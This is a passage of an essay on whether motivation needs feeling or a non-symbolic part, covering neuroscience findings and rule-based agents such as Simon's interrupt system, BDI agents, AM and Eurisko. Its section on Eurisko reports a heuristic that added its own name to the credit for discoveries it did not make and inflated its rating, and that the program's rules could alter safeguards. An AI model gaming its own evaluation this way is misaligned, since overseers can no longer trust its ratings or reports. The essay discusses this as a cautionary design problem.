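In one experiment, Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in part of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved beside their food if no one had fed them. But when the researchers put sugar solution into their mouths, the rats made the same tongue and lip movements that healthy rats make in response to sweetness. They still reacted to food as something good, even though they had stopped pursuing it.

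The former opioid addicts who pressed a lever for morphine they said they could not feel are a human example of the opposite, since they worked for the drug without reporting any pleasure. Brain scans also fit the distinction, though less directly. Habib cites work by Knutson and colleagues in which the ventral striatum became active when people expected to win money, and a different region, at the front of the brain, became active when they received it.

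These findings count against the idea that people pursue things simply because they get pleasure from having them. A felt urge could still drive the pursuit, because wanting may have a feeling of its own, as it does in a craving. The rats' tongue movements did not show that the rats felt pleasure. Berridge uses both "wanting" and "liking" for processes that may or may not be conscious.

Auto-activation deficit doesn't isolate the loss of wanting either, because some patients may have lost liking too. The professor said he did things without any liking, and the police officer no longer seemed to prefer one dish to another. Habib believes the injuries behind the condition disrupt a system that includes the ventral pallidum, which Berridge considers necessary for a normal pleasurable reaction to sweet tastes.

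### One process behind both feeling and action

Suri thinks people mistake the feeling of being motivated for the cause of their actions. On his account, a single process in the brain changes what a person does and, in creatures like us, also produces that feeling. The feeling and the action occur together so reliably that the feeling seems to cause the action.

Suri's main example is *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. When it is hungry, it becomes more willing to cross an unpleasant barrier to reach food. Suri allows that the worm may have some faint form of experience, but he finds it hard to imagine that it has anything like the rich feeling people describe. Its behaviour still changes systematically with its needs.

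The worm is good evidence that need can change behaviour without a rich feeling, but weaker evidence about people. Fish breathe without lungs, but that doesn't show that human lungs do nothing. People may have evolved a different way of getting the same result, or kept the worm's mechanism and evolved feeling as well, to handle choices that worms never face.

Better evidence would come from people whose feelings don't match their actions. The depressed patients in *Why Don't You Try Harder?* squeezed no harder for larger rewards than for smaller ones, yet they felt that they had exerted more effort. But they reported how hard the squeeze felt, not how much they wanted the money, so someone who believes that felt desire drives effort could answer that the patients lacked that desire.

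A person who touches a hot stove pulls their hand away before the burn starts to hurt, so the pain comes too late to cause the movement. Few people would call this reflex motivated, though, and the pain may still explain why the person keeps away from the stove afterwards.

LD's slow recovery is more relevant to the dispute. At first he said he had no feelings, though he thought he might have some in an exceptionally intense situation. Three years after the overdose, he was choosing films to watch, going shopping regularly, and reporting more emotion. Between examinations at 15 and 36 months, his scores for emotional indifference and loss of drive both improved by about three-quarters, while his difficulties with planning and memory barely changed. Both theories predict that feeling and drive would return together. The intuitive theory predicts it because people who regain their feelings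 should start to act again, and Suri's theory does because a process that produces both feeling and action would restore both as it recovered.

Treating feelings as by-products also raises a logical problem. If hunger pangs had no effects, they would play no part in causing people to say "I feel hungry", and something else would have to explain everything people say about feelings. Suri can avoid this problem because he denies that the feeling drives the motivated action but can consistently allow that it affects what people say and remember. That leaves open why a feeling that can lead someone to talk about food could not also help lead them to buy it.

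### Needs that people can feel

The neuropsychologist Mark Solms holds nearly the opposite view. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019), he argues that feeling is the basic form of consciousness, and that seeing and thinking come later. He thinks it is reasonable to ask why the brain's visual processing is accompanied by inner experience, but "perverse" to ask the same about the arousal of emotion, because he doesn't see how emotion could be aroused without being felt. On this view, a drive such as hunger works by being felt, and a state that wasn't felt wouldn't be hunger.

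Solms's evidence is mainly about where feelings come from. He draws on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who concluded that feelings arise in the brainstem and limbic system (areas involved in emotion), not in the cortex. The brainstem also keeps people awake. If Panksepp is right, feelings come from an old part of the brain that is well placed to influence behaviour, and aren't added afterwards by the parts used for reasoning and talking.

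But much of Solms's argument depends on his choice of words. He takes affective arousal to mean "the arousal of feeling", which can't occur without feeling. Some process in the brainstem might make an animal seek food even if the animal felt nothing. The anatomy doesn't rule this out, since Suri's deeper process could also be in the brainstem.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio starts from the body's need to keep its temperature, water, sugar and so on within certain limits to stay alive. In *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, Singer and Damasio (2025) call hunger, thirst, breathlessness and well-being *homeostatic feelings*, because they arise when the body moves away from its normal balance. They argue that these feelings have to be conscious, because they could not guide the organism towards what would keep it alive if it did not know about them.

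As evidence, they note that most nerve fibres carrying signals from the internal organs have little or no myelin, the insulation that lets other nerves send fast, all-or-nothing pulses. In mammals, about 80% of the fibres in the vagus nerve, which connects the brain with the heart, lungs and gut, have no myelin. Chemicals in the surrounding tissue can therefore affect these fibres along their length, and the fibres can carry slow, continuously varying signals. Singer and Damasio describe the body and the nervous system as merging, and they think this mixture gives rise to feeling.

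The physiology gives good reason to think that the signals behind human drives are graded, and so non-symbolic, but much less reason to think that they have to be felt. Singer and Damasio themselves describe a small structure in the brain that senses salt levels in the blood and sends signals that lead the kidneys to adjust them. This happens constantly, and presumably no one feels it. Feeling seems more likely to matter when the body can't solve the problem internally. Kidneys can save water, but someone who has run out has to find more, perhaps by asking a neighbour or digging a well, and no fixed response would cover all the possibilities.

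Joseph LeDoux, another neuroscientist, gives an account of body regulation that leaves feeling out. According to *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a review of his book of that name, he describes loops between the organs and the brain similar to those in Damasio's work, but without using words such as "hunger" or "thirst" for them. The reviewer is unconvinced and wonders why LeDoux treats animals with nervous systems as a separate realm of life if feelings were not what was new about them. LeDoux and Damasio agree on the physiology but disagree about whether feeling adds anything to it.

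### Feeling as a way of comparing options

Feeling might help people choose between very different goods. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry (2022), in *Consciousness matters*, argue that people do some things and avoid others because of the value they attach to their experiences. They suggest that experience acts as "a mental currency of sorts" (quoted in Closer to Truth's *Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry's Functional Value*). Someone deciding between a hot bath and a good dinner could then compare how each would feel, even though the two have little else in common. *Consciousness at sea*, a 2025 survey, describes the philosopher Walter Veit's similar proposal that pleasure and pain evolved as a common currency for choosing actions.

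Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025) give an evolutionary account of this in *The value of consciousness*. An animal cannot directly tell how much an action will help it survive and reproduce, but its feelings give it a rough indication. Thirst, for instance, gets more unpleasant the longer the animal goes without water. Because the animal experiences different outcomes as better or worse, it can trade one against another, as rats do when they put up with cold to get tastier food.

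The strongest evidence Moncoucy and colleagues give is pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows damage to brain areas involved in emotion. People with asymbolia can say where they have hurt themselves, but report that they no longer care. They show no distress and do not protect themselves in the usual ways, even when the cause of the pain could do lasting harm. So detecting an injury is not enough to make a person do something about it. The researchers conclude that the unpleasantness of pain is what normally gets people to act.

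This is plausible, but LD's recovery raises the same difficulty. The damage removes both the unpleasantness and the brain activity that produced it, so we cannot tell which had been protecting the person. The rats do not settle the matter either. Rats that endure cold for better food are supposed to show what feeling makes possible, but they make much the same trade as Suri's worm does when it crosses a barrier, and the worm is supposed to show what an animal can do with hardly any feeling.

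The philosopher Jerry Fodor's general objection, quoted in *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025), is that as far as anybody knows, whatever our conscious minds can do, they could do equally well if they weren't conscious. For example, a chess engine can compare things as different as a safer king and an extra pawn by scoring them on a single scale, presumably without any feeling.

Moncoucy and colleagues have another argument, which is harder to answer. They say that once feelings had become a guide to what was good for an animal, animals could start to seek feelings for their own sake. People bungee jump, run ultramarathons and watch television all night because it feels good, although none of this obviously helps them survive. In these cases the person wants the feeling itself, not something else of value that it stands for, so a number that merely ranked bungee jumping above staying at home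 would not be a substitute for the thrill.

Suri could reply that the brain process behind the thrill draws people back to the bridge, and that the thrill merely comes with it. That would explain the behaviour, but it would also mean that the jumpers are wrong about why they jump and that even careful introspection could not correct them. The experiments on swapped choices showed that people are often mistaken about their motives, so this is not absurd, but it is a lot to accept on evidence from a worm.

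### What an unfeeling machine would lack

Suri concludes that if feeling does not drive action in people, machines could be motivated without it. A machine would have to choose the kind of action the situation calls for and pursue it with appropriate intensity. Engineers would need to copy the process that does this in animals, but not the experience that accompanies it in humans. In people, that process would be the non-conscious part of motivation.

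For Solms, a drive is something felt, so an unfeeling machine would need a conscious part to be motivated as people are. Adding more non-conscious processes would not supply one. The machine might still behave as if it were hungry or curious, but it would not have drives in the sense that people do.

Moncoucy and colleagues come to a similar conclusion about value. They think experience requires some inner awareness of one's own sensations, so they consider it improbable that thermostats or large language models have experiences. They accept that a simple program could learn to collect as much reward as possible, and that we could call this its goal, but the reward would mean nothing to the program beyond the responses it triggered. Damasio instead ties feeling to a living body that can fail. Programs that learn to keep internal variables near set values imitate the way a body regulates itself,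 but they have nothing corresponding to the mixing of nerves and tissue from which he thinks feeling arises.

These claims mostly concern what a machine would experience, or whether its motivation would count as motivation, more than what it could do. Moncoucy and colleagues concede that the abilities they attribute to feeling could in principle exist without it, for instance in another species. They treat this as only a logical possibility because it would require an evolutionary history different from ours. But engineers do not have to repeat that history. Even if people could have evolved to act flexibly only by having feelings, engineers may be able to produce similar behaviour in a machine another way.

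Schmidt's patients with auto-activation deficit could follow instructions, and their bodies responded to the money, but they did not try harder for a larger sum. A machine could fail in the same way if it stored a goal and calculated the value of reaching it, but had nothing that turned that value into effort. Its engineers would have to build that connection, whether or not the machine could feel anything.

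## Can a system of explicit rules keep itself going?

Suppose engineers wrote all of a machine's goals and priorities as explicit rules, with no graded or learned quantities underneath. If AURELIS is right, the machine would follow its rules but would not be motivated. "Non-conscious" here mainly means non-symbolic, because the essay contrasts motivation with concepts and rules. The sense of "unreportable" also matters, since a system may be able to state its rules but not what makes it follow them.

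### The argument from reproducibility

AURELIS leaves some steps unstated, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Purely conscious motivation would consist entirely of concepts.
2. Someone could draw a diagram of anything that consists entirely of concepts, and reproduce it perfectly.
3. A system that someone could reproduce perfectly has no freedom.
4. A system without freedom only follows rules.
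5. Following rules is not motivation.
6. So purely conscious motivation is impossible.

The first premise equates "conscious" with "conceptual", but either can occur without the other. A baby can consciously feel the pain of a burn without having a concept of burns. The rules in a payroll program are conceptual in the relevant sense, but few people think the program is conscious. If Solms is right that hunger works by being felt, then hunger is a conscious motive that does not consist of concepts, so the premise is false and the argument fails. AURELIS could reply that "conscious" here means "conceptual". That would make the premise true, but the argument would then apply only to symbolic systems and have no bearing on feeling.

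The second premise is true of the rules but not always of the system's behavior. A program that takes input from a camera or a random-number generator may never behave the same way twice, even if every copy has identical rules. A more serious problem is that non-symbolic systems are just as easy to copy. The neural network in the current version of Stockfish contains no list of chess concepts, but anyone can copy it as exactly as the handwritten formula it replaced. If being copyable ruled out motivation, no digital system could be motivated, and giving a machine a non-conscious part would not help.

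Philosophers have long disputed whether a choice can be free if earlier events fully determined it, so the third premise is controversial. But we can ask about motivation without settling that dispute, because motivation doesn't depend on whether behavior is predictable. If a hungry woman had an exact duplicate on an exact duplicate of her street, both women would walk to the shop, and neither would be any less hungry because the other was doing the same. A payroll program that tossed a coin each month to decide whether to run would be harder to predict but no more motivated.

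The remaining claim is that following rules is not motivation. As evidence, AURELIS invites readers to try becoming motivated to lift a finger by conscious decision alone. Most readers can lift a finger whenever they like, but the example is partly right, because people usually can't make themselves want something just by deciding to. However, a programmer can make a program give a goal more weight by typing in a larger number, so this limit may apply to people and not to motivated systems in general.

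AURELIS objects that installing a "motivation module" would be coercion, not motivation. But nobody chooses to have hunger either, and we don't conclude that hungry people are unmotivated. The essay also ends less firmly than it begins. It guesses that a complex system could "most probably" evolve compassion, which it says carries motivation, from pure consciousness, though this would not be motivation as people know it. (Its separate worry, that a system might find its rules meaningless and stop, is about reasons for acting and not about copying.)

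### A rule does not apply itself

A better argument against pure rules comes from a short dialogue by Lewis Carroll, the Oxford logician who wrote the *Alice* books. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), has the tortoise accept two statements from a geometry proof:

- (A) If two things are both equal to a third thing, they are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are both equal to a third line.

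Achilles expects the tortoise to accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. The tortoise declines, because it has not accepted another statement (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to accept C, and it does, but it still hasn't accepted that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes that down as D, and so on. When the narrator comes back months later, the notebook holds a thousand and one steps, and the tortoise expects several million more.

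Carroll did not explain the moral. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in an introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, write that no one published a reply in his lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat the dialogue as a classic. On a common reading, given in Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox*, a system of logic needs rules of inference as well as axioms. A rule of inference is a way of deriving one statement from others, and writing the rule down as another statement does not derive anything. The philosopher Peter Winch, as quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, drew the broader lesson that learning to infer means learning to do something, and that no further set of rules can sum up how to apply the rules of a human activity properly.

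The same problem arises for a machine. Suppose a delivery robot's memory contains the rule "if a parcel is waiting, deliver it" and the fact "a parcel is waiting". These two entries alone don't make the robot deliver anything. Adding the rule "whenever the condition of a rule holds, do what the rule says" would only put a third entry in memory. Adding a goal such as "pursue your goals" would fail for the same reason.

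Carroll was writing about what logic can make someone believe, so applying his puzzle to action extends it. The tortoise also understands the statements and refuses to draw the conclusion, whereas a stored rule can't understand or refuse anything. But in both cases, adding more statements does not produce the missing step.

In a computer, an *interpreter* takes that step. It finds a rule whose condition matches the current situation, carries out the rule's action, and then looks again. The interpreter is usually a program too, so something else has to run it. This chain ends at the processor, whose circuits fetch and execute instructions because of how they are wired, not because they look up a rule that tells them to. The outer loop of a language-model agent does a similar job at a higher level.

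So a system made only of rules would never do anything. AURELIS is right about this, although for a different reason. Whether the interpreter counts as a non-conscious part of the system depends on what "non-conscious" means. The interpreter is presumably unfelt, but so are the rules. It doesn't count as non-symbolic in the sense used here, because it can match a rule to a situation without using any graded or learned quantity.

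A program can also report on the mechanism that keeps it running. Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat designed to discover new rules of thumb, kept a description of its own control loop among its concepts. Lenat says in *EURISKO* (1983) that this helped the program explain what it was doing and detect when it might be stuck in an endless loop. He had also hoped that Eurisko would improve the control loop, but its changes always caused bugs. The programming language and the processor still had to execute the description.

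The interpreter could also be mere machinery, like a heart, which people need in order to do anything but wouldn't list among their motives. The comparison works well for a simple interpreter, which runs important and trivial rules in the same way. It works less well when several rules match at once, because the interpreter then has to choose one, for example by taking the first on the list or the most specific. That choice affects what the system does, so the interpreter then helps to direct behaviour as well as keep it going.

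People also seem to need something that turns a goal into action. The man with the lawn mower presumably knew what he was meant to do, but he couldn't begin without prompting. He could naturally be described as having lost part of his motivation, not just some machinery. But the brain areas damaged in such patients also help to match effort to reward, which a simple interpreter does not do. Carroll's regress shows that rules need something besides rules, but not that they need anything as elaborate as a drive.

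### Neisser's complaint and Simon's reply

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser argued that human thought has three features that computer programs lacked: it is part of a process of growth, it never entirely loses its connection with emotion, and it almost always serves several motives at once. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, agreed in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) that this was a fair description of existing programs, most of which seemed to have a single top-level goal. But he thought programs of the same general kind could have the connection with emotion and the multiple motives, and he left growth for another paper.

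Simon began with a hierarchy of goals. The program "Walk to the 1400 block" has the system walk the length of a block, cross an intersection, and repeat until it reaches the right block. "Walk the length of a block" is a smaller program that alternates left and right steps until the block ends. The interpreter works down from the top until it finds a step it can carry out at once, and keeps track of its place at every level. The system doesn't need sustained enthusiasm to persist, because there is always a next step until the top goal ends.

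It also has to know when to stop. Simon listed four conditions that could end a goal:

- The system achieves the goal.
- It finds a result that is good enough, such as a chess move that wins at least a pawn.
- It uses up the time allowed, and perhaps takes the best option so far ("impatience").
- It has tried a certain set of methods and they have all failed ("discouragement").

Simon used the words in quotation marks without claiming that the program would feel impatient or discouraged. The program needs only a clock and a list of failed methods to check these conditions. They give a rule-based system a simple way to give up, which is one of the things a motivational system has to do.

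The system can serve several motives by queuing its goals or giving each one a regular turn. It can also test a single action against several standards. Simon's example was a gentleman who eats his roast beef with a knife and fork while dressed for dinner. We could equally describe his goal as satisfying his hunger or as dining in his dinner jacket.

A queue works only if the goals take up a small share of the available time and each one arises well before it becomes critical. An animal that started looking for food only when it was starving would often die before finding any. Some needs also arise without warning. Simon therefore added an *interrupt system*, which keeps checking for urgent conditions while the main program runs and can set it aside. A loud noise, a worrying memory or a bodily need could trigger an interrupt. For hunger and thirst, a drive level rises with the hours since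 the animal last ate or drank, and interrupts other activity once it passes a threshold.

Simon's reply to the complaint about multiple motives is convincing, but his reply about emotion is less complete. He identified much of emotional behaviour with interruption, and said he would largely ignore the feelings that accompany it. Interruption may explain why a sudden noise makes someone drop what they are doing, but Solms would say this leaves out the emotion itself. Simon also acknowledged that his theory probably didn't cover the intense emotion people may feel when listening to music.

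The drive level in Simon's theory is a graded quantity, so by the definition used here his system has a non-symbolic part. That part is very simple, though, and nothing about it has to be hidden. For example, a program could count the hours since its last meal and print the total. Someone still has to choose the threshold and how quickly the number rises.

### When an agent may drop a goal

Later researchers tried to say exactly what it means for an agent to be committed to a goal. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), did this by specifying the conditions under which the agent can drop it. Their central idea is the *persistent goal*. *Cohen and Levesque*, a 1994 summary of their theory, gives a definition in words. If *p* is some state of affairs, an agent has *p* as a persistent goal when:

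1. It has the goal that *p* eventually becomes true, and believes that *p* is not true now.
2. Before it drops the goal, it must come to believe either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

For example, if *p* is "there is bread in the kitchen", an agent that finds one shop closed keeps the goal, because another may be open. It can stop once it has the bread, or once it believes it will never get any. Its beliefs may be wrong, so it may give up too soon or carry on pointlessly.

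Cohen and Levesque then define an intention to act as a persistent goal of reaching a state in which the agent believed it was about to do the action and then did it. The belief requirement excludes accidents. Someone who means to ring the doorbell but rings it by stumbling against it has not carried out that intention.

The definition doesn't let an agent give up a goal because pursuing it takes too much time or effort. An agent that thinks it might find bread after searching for another month would have to keep searching. The full theory also has a version that ties a goal to a reason, so that the agent can stop looking for bread if the guests cancel, but the reason has to be there from the start. The definition also specifies only what a committed agent must do, so an engineer still has to build a mechanism that does it.

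*Belief-desire-intention* agents are the best-known attempt to do so. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) treats intentions as a separate part of an agent's state, alongside its beliefs and desires. Beliefs describe the world, desires are states the agent would like to bring about, and intentions are the ones it has committed to. A typical agent of this kind updates its beliefs, considers its options, commits to one, carries out part of a plan, and checks whether to continue.

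Designers can make the commitment stronger or weaker. A "blindly" committed agent continues until it believes it has succeeded, while a "single-minded" one also stops if it concludes that success is impossible. An "open-minded" agent can stop because it no longer has the goal. Being open-minded is useful only if something can change the agent's goals, and the basic design includes nothing that would. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) credits belief-desire-intention designs with a clear vocabulary, but similarly criticizes them for not explaining where desires come from or how their strength changes.

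### A robot with an empty list

All the goals described so far end when the agent succeeds. Computer scientists call these *achievement goals*. A *maintenance goal* is a goal of keeping something true, so the agent still has the goal even while that thing is true.

Suppose a delivery robot starts the day with three parcels and its battery at 50%. Its rules are to deliver the next parcel on its list, cross it off, and halt when the list is empty. Each delivery uses 5 percentage points of charge. The robot makes its three deliveries and halts with its battery at 35%. It has followed its rules correctly, but its program has ended, so it won't move again until someone restarts it.

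The same robot could also have a rule to keep its battery above 30%, and could wait instead of halting when its list is empty. Waiting uses one percentage point of charge an hour, and driving to the charging dock uses two points. To follow the rule, the robot has to predict how much charge the trip will use and leave at 33%, so that it reaches the dock with 31%. After the third delivery, it therefore waits for two hours and goes to charge. If it gets back to its waiting place with 98% charge, it will leave for the dock again 65 hours later. As long as its parts and the dock keep working, it can repeat this indefinitely without receiving another parcel or instruction.

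Charging would not be a persistent goal on Cohen and Levesque's definition, at least when the robot starts, because the agent must believe that the desired state is not yet true, and the battery is already above 30%. Even if the robot had adopted the goal when the battery was at 20%, it could drop the goal once the charge was high enough, so to keep itself going it needs a goal that it still has after achieving it.

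One explicit rule is therefore enough to make a machine act repeatedly without prompting. But if nobody has asked for a delivery, the machine only keeps itself able to make one. It won't look for customers unless it has a rule for that too, such as "keep at least one parcel on the list", and then someone has to decide which customers it may approach and how often.

The rule is also crude. If the charge drops to 33% when the robot is ten metres from a patient waiting for medicine, it turns back to the dock. A programmer could add an exception for medicine, then another for very short trips, and perhaps a third for medicine that can wait. Adding exceptions is manageable for a robot with two goals, but with dozens it would be easier to give each goal a number for its importance and let the robot compare them.

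### How AM chose what to do next

Lenat had tried something like this on a larger scale in the 1970s, with a program called AM that explored elementary mathematics. It had no theorem to prove or particular problem to solve. AM started with 115 basic concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb (Lenat 1979, *AM article for AI Handbook*). One heuristic was that if a concept has very few examples, a slightly less restrictive version might be more interesting.

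AM's heuristics generated tasks and attached reasons to them. AM combined the reasons for each task into a single rating, ranked the tasks on an *agenda*, and worked on the one with the highest rating. Carrying out a task could produce more tasks, and AM would then choose again.

In one run, AM's 65th task was to find examples of "divisors-of", the operation that lists the numbers dividing a given number. It printed three reasons: it had no examples yet, the related concept of multiplication had become very interesting, and it had only recently defined divisors-of. It found 26 examples in 9.2 seconds. It then looked at numbers with very few divisors and came across the primes, which have exactly two. It also noticed that every number it found with exactly three divisors was a perfect square, and it based its next task on that, though no one had told it to investigate such numbers.

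The ratings also affected effort. AM gave more time and memory to tasks with better reasons behind them, and moved on when a task's allowance ran out. Schmidt's patients seemed to lack this connection between value and effort. AM also gave extra credit to tasks similar to the one it had just done, so it tended to stay with a subject for a while.

AM's motivation was partly non-symbolic, because the program used graded ratings to choose its next task. The motivation was not hidden, since AM could print the reasons for its current task at any time, but it could not explain why those reasons were good. Lenat had made those judgments in advance, deciding, for example, that extreme cases were worth examining.

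He also tested how much task order mattered by having AM alternate between the best task and one chosen at random. AM still ran about half as fast as before, but the person watching no longer found it believable as a rational researcher. The ratings seem to have mattered more to how purposeful AM looked than to whether it made discoveries. This is one observer's impression of one program, so it is weak evidence about motivation in general.

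### Why AM ran down

In a couple of hours, AM defined about 300 new concepts, around half of them well known to mathematicians. It arrived at the natural numbers and conjectured that every number can be factored into primes in only one way. But as it moved further from its starting concepts, its heuristics became less useful. It never mastered ideas such as remainders and exponents, and it stopped making progress in number theory. AM was running out of interesting tasks, though its agenda could still contain plenty of others.

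Lenat first thought the main problem was that AM could discover new concepts but not new heuristics. This seems partly right, since rules that find patterns in small sets well may help little with advanced number theory. He later decided that AM's early success also needed explaining. AM made new concepts by changing short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp, and because Lisp is closely tied to mathematics, small changes often produced something mathematically meaningful. Lenat and Brown reconsidered where AM and Eurisko got their power in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987), an outside assessment, concluded that AM's apparent promise "was not borne out".

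AM continued to work on whichever task had the highest rating, but its rating standards no longer led it to much that was worth finding. Its decline was therefore not a loss of motivation in the ordinary sense, as when a bored mathematician still has good ideas but no longer cares about them.

### A heuristic that took the credit

Lenat built Eurisko to overcome this problem. It treated heuristics as concepts, so it could study, change and create them the way AM had created new kinds of number. When Lenat applied AM's methods to heuristics, the results were almost always useless or worse. He had to design a new language for describing heuristics before small changes to them usually made sense.

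Eurisko had a separate agenda for each broad topic, which stopped it from abandoning a subject as soon as progress slowed. Its rules had it check, before starting a task, whether the reasons for doing it were still good, and lower the task's rating if they weren't. If a task failed, the rules usually had Eurisko put it back on the agenda, along with other tasks that might make it possible.

Eurisko also revised its priorities in response to results. Lenat had it design fleets for *Traveller*, a science-fiction war game, after adding 146 concepts about the game by hand. Each concept had a "Worth", a number from 0 to 1,000. Energy guns started at 500 but fell to 100, because simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship invulnerable to them. Eurisko's fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982, although Johnson, a journalist who wrote about the first win, notes that Lenat gave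 the program some help. When Eurisko ran out of things to try in *Traveller*, its agenda for that game shrank, and after some days the program merged it back into the agenda for games in general.

Lenat's best-known story about Eurisko concerns a heuristic that the program created. The heuristic's Worth rose almost to the maximum, and at first he couldn't see why. Then he found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable discovery, this heuristic added its own name to the list of the heuristics responsible, even though it had contributed nothing.

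Lenat's program Eurisko gave higher ratings to rules associated with valuable discoveries, and it produced a rule that created this association directly. The rule did this without greed or any concept of credit. Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the program's rules could change any safeguard he wrote into it. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rules could not change it.

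In Eurisko, energy guns lost their rating because ships that carried them lost battles, and no rule could change those losses by editing a number. The self-crediting heuristic gained its rating without such a test. A system that can rewrite all its priorities needs some standard that it can't rewrite at will. Otherwise, a high rating may no longer mean that something is worth doing.

### Where new goals and priorities come from

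Rule-based systems can produce goals that nobody gave them. The simplest are means to existing goals. For example, a robot that has to deliver a parcel may add the goal of finding the lift. Lenat's program AM went further, using its rules to investigate kinds of number that he had not listed.

The standards for choosing between goals are harder to produce. A rule can change them, but only by applying another standard, such as "lower the rating of weapons that lose battles". The system could revise that standard too, but it can't justify every standard by appealing to a further one. At some point it has to treat some results as better than others without further justification. This resembles Carroll's regress, except that the system already acts and the problem is what it should prefer.

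In practice, the preference usually comes from a designer. Mikeda and Goertzel propose giving conversational agents a set of needs, such as competence and affiliation, which the agent tries to keep within acceptable ranges. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) makes built-in "core directives" a requirement for genuine intelligence but reports no working system. Either proposal would give an agent an initial preference, but a person would still have to choose the needs or directives. This does not show that the agent's motivation would be fake, since people did not choose their basic needs either.

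The priorities can still be reportable, since a program can print its directives and the current rating of every task. They also don't strictly have to be graded. A delivery robot could follow a fixed order, with safety first, charging second and parcels third. But then a very urgent parcel couldn't outweigh a slightly low battery unless someone wrote a rule for that case. Graded priorities are a practical way to handle trade-offs the programmer didn't foresee.

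Priorities also have to change when the situation does. Simon's rising drive levels would make food and water more urgent over time, and a falling battery does the same for the robot's need to recharge. AM's ratings changed as it made discoveries, but it had no need that could build up during other work and eventually interrupt it. When its work on number theory stalled, it did not search for another field. It began finding new connections again after Lenat gave it some concepts from geometry.

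## Would a system that saw its goals as arbitrary stop pursuing them?

AURELIS worries about a future superintelligent system that strictly follows its rules until, one day, it finds them "lifeless and meaningless". Unlike Lenat's program AM, which ran short of interesting tasks, this system would still have plenty to do. If it then stopped, a civilisation that had come to depend on it would be in trouble.

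AURELIS raises this as a question, but its reasoning seems to have two steps. An intelligent enough system will notice that nothing justifies its most basic rules, and it will then have no motive to follow them. The first step is plausible, because no system can justify every standard by appealing to a further one. The second assumes that judging a goal pointless removes the motive to pursue it. AURELIS supports this only by claiming that whatever motivates people is meaningful to them, and that whatever is meaningful to them motivates them.

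An agent should stop pursuing a goal that is pointless in the sense that it no longer serves its purpose. A delivery robot that learns its destination no longer exists should turn back, because the trip was only a means of getting a parcel to someone. Philosophers call a goal of this kind *instrumental*, and call a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake *final*. The worry that a system would stop pursuing goals it saw as arbitrary is about final goals, which can't turn out to be useless in the way the trip did because they were never for anything else.

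### Can a belief remove a motive?

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes the corner shop sells bread will go there only if she also wants bread, or something else the trip would get her. In *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, Law describes this as a fairly standard view in the philosophy of mind and names Michael Smith as its most prominent contemporary defender.

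Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, relies on a difference in "direction of fit" between beliefs and desires. Elizabeth Anscombe gives the example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his list, he has made a mistake in shopping, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record because they have to fit the world, while desires are like the list because the world has to fit them. Smith argues that having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit, so anyone with a goal has a desire.

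On the Humean view, "my goal is arbitrary" is a belief, and it may be true without removing any desire. Some Humeans add that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among the premises. On their account, a stamp collector who decides that collecting stamps is arbitrary will give it up only if she also wants to avoid spending her evenings on arbitrary things.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Smith treats a desire as a set of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs. His theory is easy to apply to machines because it does not define desire as a feeling. A robot that drives to its dock whenever it registers a low battery has at least a simple disposition of this kind. The notes also warn that if anything that gets someone to act counts as a desire, then every action trivially involves one, and the theory cannot help us decide whether a judgement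 could start or stop an action by itself.

Christine Korsgaard takes a different view in *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), her lectures on why moral claims bind us. She argues that people can step back from a desire and ask whether it is really a reason to act. "The reflective mind cannot settle for perception and desire," she writes in a passage that *Reflective deliberation* quotes. Such a mind needs a reason. A thirsty person, for example, decides whether to act on her thirst, and if she finds no reason to, she lacks something a reflective agent needs.

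Korsgaard's argument is the best support for AURELIS's worry, but it doesn't show that the machine would stop. She describes what reflective agents need in order to act for reasons, but she doesn't predict what they will do when they can't find any. Stopping also needs a reason, and an agent with no reason to carry on doesn't necessarily have one to stop. *Universality and the Reflective Self*, a comment on Korsgaard's view, raises the question of why a reflective self has to decide anything. People notice that they are mortal without having to decide whether to be, and an agent might notice its goals without having to decide whether to have them.

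### People who carry on anyway

The philosopher Thomas Nagel thinks people are already in the position that AURELIS warns machines could end up in. In *The Absurd* (1971), he starts by rejecting some common reasons for thinking life absurd. One is that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. Nagel replies that if so, nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that today's actions won't matter then.

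He traces absurdity to a conflict between two points of view. People take their health, work and families very seriously, but they can also step back and see all these concerns as arbitrary. A larger purpose such as the progress of science doesn't resolve the conflict, because they can step back from that too. Chains of justification have to end somewhere, and they usually end in ordinary places. For example, a person with a headache takes an aspirin without establishing why her comfort matters.

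People who see their goals as arbitrary go back to their lives, perhaps with some irony. Nagel concludes that "something more basic" than reason or justification sustains them, since they go on in the same way after they run out of reasons.

Nagel's evidence is an observation about ordinary life, and there are exceptions. Depressed people often find everything pointless and also do very little. But the loss of drive may come first, or both may have the same cause, so these cases don't show that judging things pointless makes people less active. Habib's patient, the professor who lost his drive after several strokes, still believed that he ought to do things but began almost nothing. Nagel's doubters, by contrast, no longer think their goals are justified but are still driven to pursue them. If both descriptions are right, thinking that something is worth doing and being moved to do it can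 each occur without the other.

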